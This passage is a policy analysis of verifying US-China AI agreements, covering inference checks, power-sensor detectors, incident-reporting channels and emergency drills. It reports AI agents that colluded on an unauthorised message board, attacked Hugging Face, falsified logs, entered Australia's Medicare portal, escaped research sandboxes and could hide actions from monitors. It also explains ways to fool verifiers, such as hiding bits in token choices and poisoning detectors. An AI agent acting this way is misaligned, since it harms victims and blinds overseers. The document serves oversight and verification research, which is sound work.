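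Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as producing it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. A mathematical proof that needed no re-running would be far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, on top of 23 days of preparation.

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier doesn't have to tolerate any difference between runs. He found that two runs with the same chip type, software, model and number of simultaneous requests (the batch size) gave results identical to the last bit, except when they used a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed, so the operator would mainly have to record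 one extra whole number per step, the batch size.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the chips' exact results. It reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chips, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a small model with 4 billion weights, and once on a full pass through that model. If the program also works for the largest models, the neutral data centre wouldn't need the same chips as B, and B could no longer blame rounding for a wrong answer.

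Karvonen and colleagues expected that exact matches would rarely be practical, but they were considering customers checking companies with varied equipment. A treaty could require operators to record their settings and avoid the unpredictable routines, so Cankaya's approach seems better suited to a treaty.

Even an exact match doesn't show that a chip did nothing else. B might process a forbidden request in the same batch as a declared one and leave it out of the records. The batch size usually affects the rounding, so verifiers could often detect a false batch size. But when Cankaya's models were processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference, so a hidden request could leave the answer unchanged. Verifiers would need another way to account for the chip's time.

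### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each one, fully developed, is meant to provide assurance without the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Software, models or data that differ from the declaration | On sale, but not secure against a state that owns the chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
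| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Chip time that the declared work doesn't explain | Researchers have tested parts of it on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Could start soon, with uncertain effect |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon, with uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Violations found through spies, hacking or intercepted messages | Exists, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

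Baker and colleagues combine the layers because each has different weaknesses. A forged attestation, for example, does not stop an engineer from reporting the forgery. If each layer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the layers fail independently, the chance that three layers all miss it is 2.7 per cent.

The technical layers are less independent than the human ones, though. Network taps and analogue sensors both need a secure place to analyse secret data. If B had corrupted the neutral data centre where this is done, several layers could fail together. One technical layer and a good whistleblower programme might therefore give more protection than two technical layers. But whistleblowers may be scarce in a country that punishes them severely.

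The assessment draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only workloads that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the scheme works in theory.

Researchers have since begun testing the sensor layer on real chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), they clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computation. Software correctly identified the type of work 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training disguised in three of these ways.

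Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but trained his detector only on permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector flagged anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. It found all 188 short bursts of training mixed in with inference, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

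One false alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. But if every chip in B's data centre produced alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips or ignore most of the alarms.

B could also sabotage the detector while it was learning. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of recorded training to about 28 minutes of supposedly permitted recordings was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. Testing the detector on ordinary training didn't expose the fault. He did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after seeing what the detector catches, as an intelligence agency surely would.

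Both experiments looked for training, which also limits their relevance to the rule about approved models. A forbidden model answering questions may use power in much the same way as an approved one. Power readings would be more useful for showing that chips were idle when B said they were.

### Built into the chip or attached to it?

New features inside AI chips could provide the most detailed evidence, but they are hard for a rival to trust. Companies keep their chip designs secret, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A hidden function could let the manufacturer's government spy on the owner. Nvidia and Huawei might both have to help develop the features, and the new chips would then take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing.

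Devices outside the chip can be much simpler. A network tap does only one thing, so the two states could build it together in an older kind of chip plant, or each install their own and compare the results. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. Chipmakers would have less to do, but data-centre operators would have to open their buildings, rearrange cables and accept permanent monitoring. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips.

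An intermediate option is a secure processor that is fitted beside an existing AI chip and can record snapshots of the chip's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

External devices look like the better investment if governments want results soon. They work with the hardware that companies already own, and both states can examine them. The existing chip features are worth adding, but governments would be unwise to depend on them for now.

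Both approaches need enclosures that stop B from tampering with the equipment. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure can either show inspectors that somebody has opened it or disable the chip when somebody tries. Enclosures that only show tampering are probably simpler, because they don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, but they are useful only if inspectors come back to check them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing seals and camera systems for chips already in use.

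Neither work reports a test in which someone tried to break into an enclosure around AI chips. The start-up TamperSec is developing such an enclosure, and jonathan h claimed in a job advertisement for the company on the forum LessWrong that it prevents changes as small as a few nanometres. Maintenance is another difficulty, because AI chips often fail and inspectors would have to be present each time B opened an enclosure to replace one.

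### What still leaks

Ordinary answers can carry hidden messages. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, B can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and blame the choice on rounding errors. B could use this method to send out the results of a forbidden model inside the data centre, hidden in answers that appear to come from an approved one.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied this channel in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) because thieves could use it to steal a model. They proved limits on how much information an attacker could hide from a verifier who re-runs the answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, their detector reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

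That protects well against theft but is much less useful for the rule in the example. At one terabyte in 200 days, up to 5 gigabytes a day could still get out, roughly the text of 5,000 long books. A secret model could send out a great many answers that way. Cankaya's exact matching would prevent most of this leakage if it worked at full scale. Messages going in are harder to control, because customers can write whatever they like and B could pose as a customer.

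Many AI systems now search the web or operate other software. Harack and colleagues say their schemes alone can't verify such computations, because an outside tool gives the model another way to send and receive data. They call the resulting problems "potentially unresolvable". A rule that covered only models without such tools would be much easier to verify, but it would leave out a large and growing part of what companies sell.

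Information can also leak to A. A can estimate roughly how busy the data centre is from the number of hashes, and can see how B arranges its hardware during inspections. The secret tests in the neutral data centre are a more direct danger. For example, A could test whether B's model knows how to find a certain type of submarine, and would learn something about B's navy from the result. Each yes-or-no result reveals very little, but A could run thousands of tests.

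Harack and colleagues hope researchers can develop ways to show that a secret test does only what its author claims. Until then, B could limit the number of tests and insist on simple results, though this would make violations easier to miss.

### Military and intelligence computing

These leaks matter most when the data centre belongs to an army or an intelligence service. The neutral data centre needs the question to check an answer, and while a chatbot company's question might concern a customer's holiday plans, an intelligence service's might contain the name of an agent in A's government. If A broke into the neutral data centre even once, the damage to B could far outweigh anything B gained from the agreement.

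Exempting such sites would give B somewhere to run its forbidden models. States could instead delay the checks until the secrets were less sensitive. A two-year delay might protect a military plan, but A would learn of a violation two years late. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors checking the chips don't also see the latest missiles.

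They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which a state could move to undisclosed locations. They don't work out the details, but in one possible version, inspectors from both states would check and seal a container full of chips, and B would then take it to a secret base. The container would keep producing hashes of its work, and A would never learn where it was. This could remove the objection that a chip registry gives an enemy a list of targets.

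But A's inspectors couldn't visit the container at the base, so B would have the unsupervised physical access that the attacks on confidential computing require. B would have to bring the container back regularly for inspection, and the seals would have to reveal any tampering in the meantime. If a chip failed, it would stay broken until the next inspection.

The container would also have to communicate without giving away its position. A live connection could reveal roughly where it was, because signal delays indicate distance. B could deliver the hashes on a storage device instead, but A would get them later. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify a data centre with no outside connection.

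Size is also a limitation. At the density given earlier for small sites, a 12-metre container holds about 100 H100s, so 10,000 would need about 100 containers. Newer equipment may be denser, but a large fleet of containers would still be difficult to hide from satellites. The idea seems best suited to a modest number of military chips that both sides have already agreed to allow.

### Could this work within a few years?

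Harack and colleagues forecast in July 2025 that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The other assessments described earlier are compatible with this forecast but are worded less confidently.

No major effort devoted to verification has started yet. The *Scaling Trust* programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, has nearly £50 million, but it funds ways for AI agents to coordinate securely. Some of its results may be useful for treaties. Much of the work aimed directly at verification comes from small teams, and several of the experiments described here involved people from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. This research is cheap by the standards of arms control and has produced a lot for the money.

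Since the forecast, re-running inference has gone from a rough comparison to an exact match in some tests, and confidential computing now covers groups of chips. But the network device is still a design, and the neutral data centre doesn't exist. The attacks on confidential computing have made one of the two schemes look weaker than it did in July 2025.

Engineers still need a way to inspect thousands of servers for hidden parts, and to show that a cluster ran only its declared work. They also need to find out whether exact re-running works on the largest models, and whether a neutral data centre can keep secrets from two governments that both want to read them. Apart from the attacks on confidential computing, the published tests used disguises and faults that the researchers chose themselves. None tested a complete system against a team with the skills and budget of an intelligence agency.

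A forecast of a few years is therefore reasonable for commercial data centres and a rule about models that serve the public, if governments pay for the work and accept some risk of missing small violations. It looks too optimistic for military sites, because better equipment would reduce the risk of exposing secrets, but not enough for most governments to accept it.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and hired attackers to speed up progress. An AI company could run such a trial in one of its own data centres without a treaty, with a team trying to get a forbidden model past the checks.

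## A duty to report AI incidents to another state

Inspectors can examine chips and training runs, but a state can break a promise to warn others of AI accidents simply by keeping quiet. In September 2026 the United States and China took a step towards such a promise by agreeing on an incident channel, but their published wording falls well short of a duty to report.

### What the two governments agreed

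Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), using the abbreviation for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

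Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions are nearly identical. But neither government committed to sending any messages through the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the published text omits even that limit.

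Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Treasury released the text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models.

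That is more precise than the September wording, because it covers speed, seriousness and whose models are involved. However, it is one government's description, and it concerns what each side should be able to do, so a state could have a line for prompt warnings and never use it.

People on the Chinese side seem to want firmer rules. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It lists what the governments still have to settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a state that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make the channel much more like a treaty, which the American government may not want. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, supports the dialogue but has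 written that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The leaders themselves discussed AI that month. The Chinese government's account of their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

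The dialogue is a separate meeting between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Abiri (2026) still described it as due that month in a Caixin column on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting.

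It is also unclear which offices would run the channel. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, United Daily News reports. Finance and trade officials are an odd choice to respond to an alert about an AI system that is out of control. A government that suspends trade talks over a dispute might also suspend the AI talks.

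An earlier channel for talks on AI between the United States and China did not survive the change of American government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Permanent staff at a named office on each side would probably have given the channel a better chance of lasting.

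### Three promises with different tests

The channel could support a promise to keep a line open, a promise to report promptly, or a promise to report every qualifying incident.

A state can test an open line by using it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and exchanged test messages on it every hour. If A sends a test message each day and B's duty officer answers within ten minutes, A knows that the equipment works and someone is staffing the line. But A still doesn't know whether B would answer in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Still, the test is cheap and reveals almost nothing secret, so this promise does well on both technical and political verifiability.

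To check whether B reported promptly, A needs to know when the event happened and when B learned of it. Suppose B must report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. A finds traces in its own computers of an intrusion dated 1 March, and B reports the intrusion on 20 March. B has kept its promise if its officials first heard of the intrusion on 19 March, but not if they had known for two weeks. The traces don't show when B's officials found out, so A would need records from inside B's government or the company concerned.

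Completeness is much harder to check, because A would have to know about incidents that B never mentioned. A can make a rough estimate by comparing two lists. Suppose B reports 30 incidents in a year, while A independently discovers 20 that came from B, and 15 of those are among B's reports. B has reported 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, of the incidents A can check. If the same share holds for all incidents, the total is

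30 ÷ 0.75 = 40.

B has then left ten incidents unreported, five of which A has found. But the calculation assumes that B is equally likely to report an incident whether or not A can see it. A state that wants to hide incidents would be more likely to report the ones the other state can see, so the true total could be far higher than 40.

### Chernobyl and the wind

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Other Swedish stations also measured high radiation, and Swedish scientists worked out from the wind and the mixture of radioactive substances that the source was a damaged reactor to the south-east. Moscow made a short public announcement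 that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

The delay mattered to neighbouring countries because iodine tablets protect people from radioactive iodine best when taken before exposure or very soon after it. Poland detected the fallout through its own monitoring stations and began handing out iodine on 29 April, eventually to more than ten million children. If the Soviet Union had warned Poland on the first day, Poland could probably have started before the cloud arrived.

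States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member must also name a contact point available at all hours.

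The convention does not provide for inspections to find unreported accidents. Outsiders rely mainly on radiation monitors, which work without the consent of the state where the accident happened. A government can't easily evade them, because wind carries radioactive material across borders. A large release is likely to be detected, so a government gains little by trying to hide one. The duty to report excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily.

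A state may not admit to an accident even after other states detect it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to threaten health there, so a government could also use the convention's vague threshold to argue that it didn't have to report the release.

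### Disease outbreaks and unofficial reports

An outbreak is harder to detect from abroad than a radioactive cloud. SARS, a new form of pneumonia, began spreading in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. The government informed the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, after rumours had spread online. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the disease and carried it abroad, and the epidemic killed 774 people in all.

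States then rewrote the regulations. Instead of relying on a short list of diseases, governments now ask four questions about an event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

A state must report an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO.

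The rewritten regulations also let WHO act on unofficial information. If it hears of an outbreak from doctors, journalists or another country, it can ask the government to confirm it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. This makes it easier to check whether a government is failing to report an outbreak, because WHO can ask a specific question and record when the government answers.

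The procedure had a mixed result at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019 and asked for information the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the regulations allow, and did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was passing between people. A first reply can therefore leave out what other countries most need to know.

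Honest reporting can also harm whoever reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government deciding whether to report the next variant would remember that. An AI company whose warning led other countries to ban its products might hesitate to report another incident.

### The Hugging Face attack

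Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In the first, from 11 to 13 July, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The victim therefore announced the intrusion four days before the developer identified the intruders. This is worrying for a promise to report promptly, because if OpenAI had been required to warn a foreign government within 24 hours of discovering an incident involving its models, it could have met the deadline with a warning that arrived ten days after the attack began.

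Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but much of what happened took place inside OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Anyone trying to prevent a second attack would need to know about the message board, but Hugging Face had no way of seeing it.

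### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. That is far longer than the attack on Hugging Face took to become public, even though the victim here was a government. Apparently officials had not discovered the agent from the portal's own records in the meantime, and an intruder that only looks at data may leave few signs.

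Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an American attack. China would probably have been more suspicious if it had made the same discovery. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing also warns that states could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

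A government is more believable if it reports an intrusion before the victim finds it than if it explains afterwards. A government that writes "one of our companies' agents has entered your health system, and here is how to find it" gives up any advantage from secrecy. If it says this only after being caught, the victim has to consider whether the intrusion was a failed spying operation.

### What plays the part of the wind?

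For AI incidents that cross a border, the nearest equivalent of Sweden's radiation monitors is the victim's own security system, which is a weaker instrument. Radioactive fallout spreads over many countries, so several governments can measure it independently, and it carries physical clues to its source. An intrusion may leave traces in only one organisation's computers, and an AI agent can work from rented servers in a third country and delete records as it goes.

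| Event | Who outside the laboratory might notice | What they probably couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems | The victim, possibly within days | Whose agents they are, and whether anyone ordered the attack |
| An agent quietly reads data on a foreign server | The victim, if it studies its access records | Whether the intruder was an AI or a person |
| A thief copies a secret model | Intelligence services, or people who come across the copy | When the theft happened and how much the thief took |
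| Staff stop an agent that has evaded its restrictions but not left the laboratory | Nobody, unless an employee talks | That anything happened |

The last event, an agent evading its restrictions, may be the most useful to hear about because it can give warning before anyone is harmed. It is also the only one with no outside sign that would reliably alert other states. Whistleblowers and spies might reveal it, but a state can't test whether they would reveal every such event. The satellites, power meters and chip registries used to check compute would not help much either, because an agent can evade its restrictions while running on declared chips during a permitted job.

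Security companies, cloud providers and operators of large websites could raise the alarm, as doctors and journalists do when they alert WHO. If several of them noticed the same strange behaviour in one week, they could pass the evidence to the channel, and the state the agents seemed to come from would have to answer. That state would find it harder to stay silent about intrusions that affect many victims, but this reporting would not help with incidents that stay inside a laboratory.

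### Which incidents should trigger a report?

The American and Chinese governments now seem closer on this than they were in Geneva. People who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the two sides were discussing an emergency line for risks that included runaway agents.

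Experts interviewed by VOA differ on which AI incidents would warrant a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for a report is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

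If the victims of the two 2026 incidents had been in China, Triolo's trigger would have covered both incidents. Chan's might have covered neither, unless the governments counted a breach of health data as serious harm. A rule based on harm would produce fewer reports, but it may take weeks to learn how much harm an intrusion has done. A rule based on access is easier to apply on the first day, but it could produce many trivial reports.

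Sisson's first category is the only one that clearly covers accidents inside a laboratory, and it is the hardest to check. The weakness of her second category is that a state will not report an attack it ordered, though it might call the attack an accident if the victim finds out.

A compromise modelled on the health regulations could work. The governments could agree that a few events always require a report, such as an agent entering the other country's hospitals, power grid or government networks. For everything else, they could decide whether a report is required by using a short set of questions about harm, control and the chance of spread. They could still argue about borderline cases, but a state would have trouble explaining why it hadn't reported an event on the list.

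### Why domestic reporting has to come first

A government can't report incidents to another state if its companies haven't told it about them. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for informing each other. He also expects the channel between them to need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

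The time before a foreign government hears of an incident has several parts:

time for the company to notice + time to tell its own government + time for that government to assess and report.

California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Suppose a national law copied that deadline, and the channel copied the 72 hours of the health regulations. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, so a foreign government might have heard about a similar attack after

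9 + 15 + 3 = 27 days.

Everyone would have met their deadlines. Cutting the government's deadline from three days to one would save only two days, while cutting the company's from 15 days to one would bring the total down to 13 days.

Domestic definitions can leave gaps too. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them in ways that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a company could dispute whether it had to report a similar one.

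Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set a shorter deadline for operators of critical infrastructure, who must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. This duty falls on the organisation whose systems are affected, so covering the developer of an agent that attacked someone else would require a separate duty.

Each state can also read the other's domestic laws. If the United States required companies to report incidents within two days and fined those that missed the deadline, China would have some evidence that the US government was likely to learn of incidents. China would still have to rely on the US government's account of what happened next. The Chinese state can put companies under heavy pressure to keep quiet in public, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether Chinese officials had received a report.

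### What better definitions, logs and auditors would add

A shared definition of an incident is the easiest improvement because it requires no equipment or access. It also turns some disputes about judgement into disputes about facts. Yuyuan Tantian puts common categories of risk first on its list for the dialogue, since governments that mean different things by a major risk can't coordinate their response to one. It also argues that without reports there will be no collection of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. A definition wouldn't reveal a hidden incident, but if one came to light, the definition would make it clear whether the state should have reported it.

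Protected logs would mainly help show whether a report was prompt and whether an intrusion was an accident. Each entry would include a hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry would change every hash after it. If a company sent the latest hash to an outside body every hour, nobody could rewrite more than the last hour of entries without being found out. Given the reported attempt in July to falsify logs, the system would have to run on computers the agents can't reach.

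After an intrusion, the company could use its log to show investigators what instructions it had given the agents and when its staff first received an alarm. That would be far better evidence than a message saying "it was an accident". But the same log might reveal how the company trains its models, which weaknesses its agents had found in other people's software and how to exploit them. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A first warning could give only the time, the affected systems, whether the agents were still active and whom to call.

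A log also proves nothing about activity it didn't record. A company could run a second set of agents without logging them. Its staff could also delay opening an alarm so that the official discovery came later. Rules could start the reporting period when the alarm appeared, whether or not anyone had read it.

Outside audits are the best of these tools for checking whether reports are complete, because auditors could look for incidents that a company had left out. An auditor with access to the company's internal alarms could pick a random sample, judge which ones met the shared definition and check whether the company had reported them. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident, at least with the developer's cooperation. However, it started from an attack that the victim had already made public, and finding an incident that nobody outside knows about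 would be harder.

Rival governments would also have to trust each other's auditors, and Beijing might suspect American evaluators inside OpenAI of keeping quiet about an accident with military implications. Letting each country's auditors into the other's laboratories would expose what each wants to keep secret. As a compromise, each side's auditors could publish totals, such as how many alarms they examined and how many qualifying incidents the companies had failed to report. The other side couldn't verify these totals directly, but it could compare them with the incidents found by victims in its own country.

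Together, these tools could make a promise to report promptly reasonably verifiable for incidents that reach another country. It would still be hard to verify that a state was reporting every accident inside its laboratories, and harder still for military accidents. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

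Both governments could still learn from incidents that are no longer secret. Experts told VOA that a first exchange about recent incidents would be a sign that the two sides are serious. Each could say when it would have sent a warning about the attack on Hugging Face, which office would have sent it and what it would have left out. If one side answered "within a day" and the other "never", they would discover before an accident that they disagree about the duty to report.

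## Joint readiness to detect and stop a dangerous AI system

A government that learns of a dangerous AI system in another country can do little unless someone there can stop it. In September 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Venice to work on this problem at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants.

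IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would first give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed beforehand. An international body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, and states that refused might lose access to other countries' markets.

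The participants did not explain how one state would check another's preparations, but they asked governments and philanthropists to pay for research on that. Two years later, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly advised the US government to build up the ability to respond to automated AI research and to speed up the development of verification technology that rivals could both use. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that the government would have little reason to regret if the danger never came.

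### Detecting, warning and stopping

Harack and colleagues divide emergency preparation into detecting a dangerous system, alerting states and others, and responding. Detection requires extensive access to the computations, so it needs much the same equipment as verifying rules for data centres and is unlikely to be ready sooner.

Detecting a dangerous AI system may require even more access than verifying a limit on training, because it requires knowing what the model is doing. No government is likely to let a rival see that. An agreement on readiness could require less access, because each state would monitor its own data centres and check only that the other was able to do the same.

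AI companies already run small versions of such a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the one OpenAI expanded after its agents attacked Hugging Face:

1. Software examines the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes.
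3. If a serious breach looks likely, the staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If both deadlines are met, suspicious work stops within about an hour after the software detects it. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computation it covers. That is a substantial increase, but a government worried about losing control of a model could probably accept it.

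Still, such systems can miss things. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour behind its security incidents. Both companies had full access to their own models. A state could therefore keep a promise to maintain detection equipment and still overlook a dangerous system.

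### Plans, people and drills

State A can most easily check whether state B has a plan. B can hand over a document that lists the responsible authority, its legal powers, the deadlines and the people to call. This reveals few secrets, but it is weak evidence of readiness, because B may never have hired the staff or bought the equipment the plan requires.

A visit by foreign experts can settle that. In public health, the World Health Organization runs such a review, called the Joint External Evaluation. A government first rates its own ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Foreign experts then visit for about a week and agree with the government on scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5. In the IAEA's emergency preparedness reviews, experts from other countries compare the host's arrangements for a nuclear accident with the agency's safety standards. Both reviews are voluntary, so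 a government with something to hide can decline or choose a convenient date.

Exercises provide better evidence because they test whether the people and equipment work together. The IAEA runs drills that range from checking whether a country's contact point answers to simulating a severe accident. An AI version might go like this:

1. A and B agree on a harmless program that imitates a dangerous system, for instance by trying to copy itself to a forbidden server.
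2. On the morning of the drill, A's inspectors pick one of B's data centres at random and start the program there.
3. They record how long it takes until the alarm sounds, until B's authority hears of it and until the chips stop.

Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. If B had a 14 per cent chance of failing each drill, it would still pass 20 in a row about 5 per cent of the time:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

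Even if all twenty tests succeed, the 95 per cent confidence limit still allows a failure rate of up to about one in seven. B's staff would also be more alert than usual with foreign inspectors in the building, and a real system might behave quite differently from the test program.

Drills can expose more than visits do. In September 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI could repair the flaws before telling anyone, but a state that failed in the same way in front of a rival's inspectors would have shown them how to break in.

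No drill can test whether B's leaders would act in a real emergency. The dangerous system might be B's most capable, the emergency might come during a crisis with A, and B's leaders might well wait another day to be sure.

### Do good scores predict good performance?

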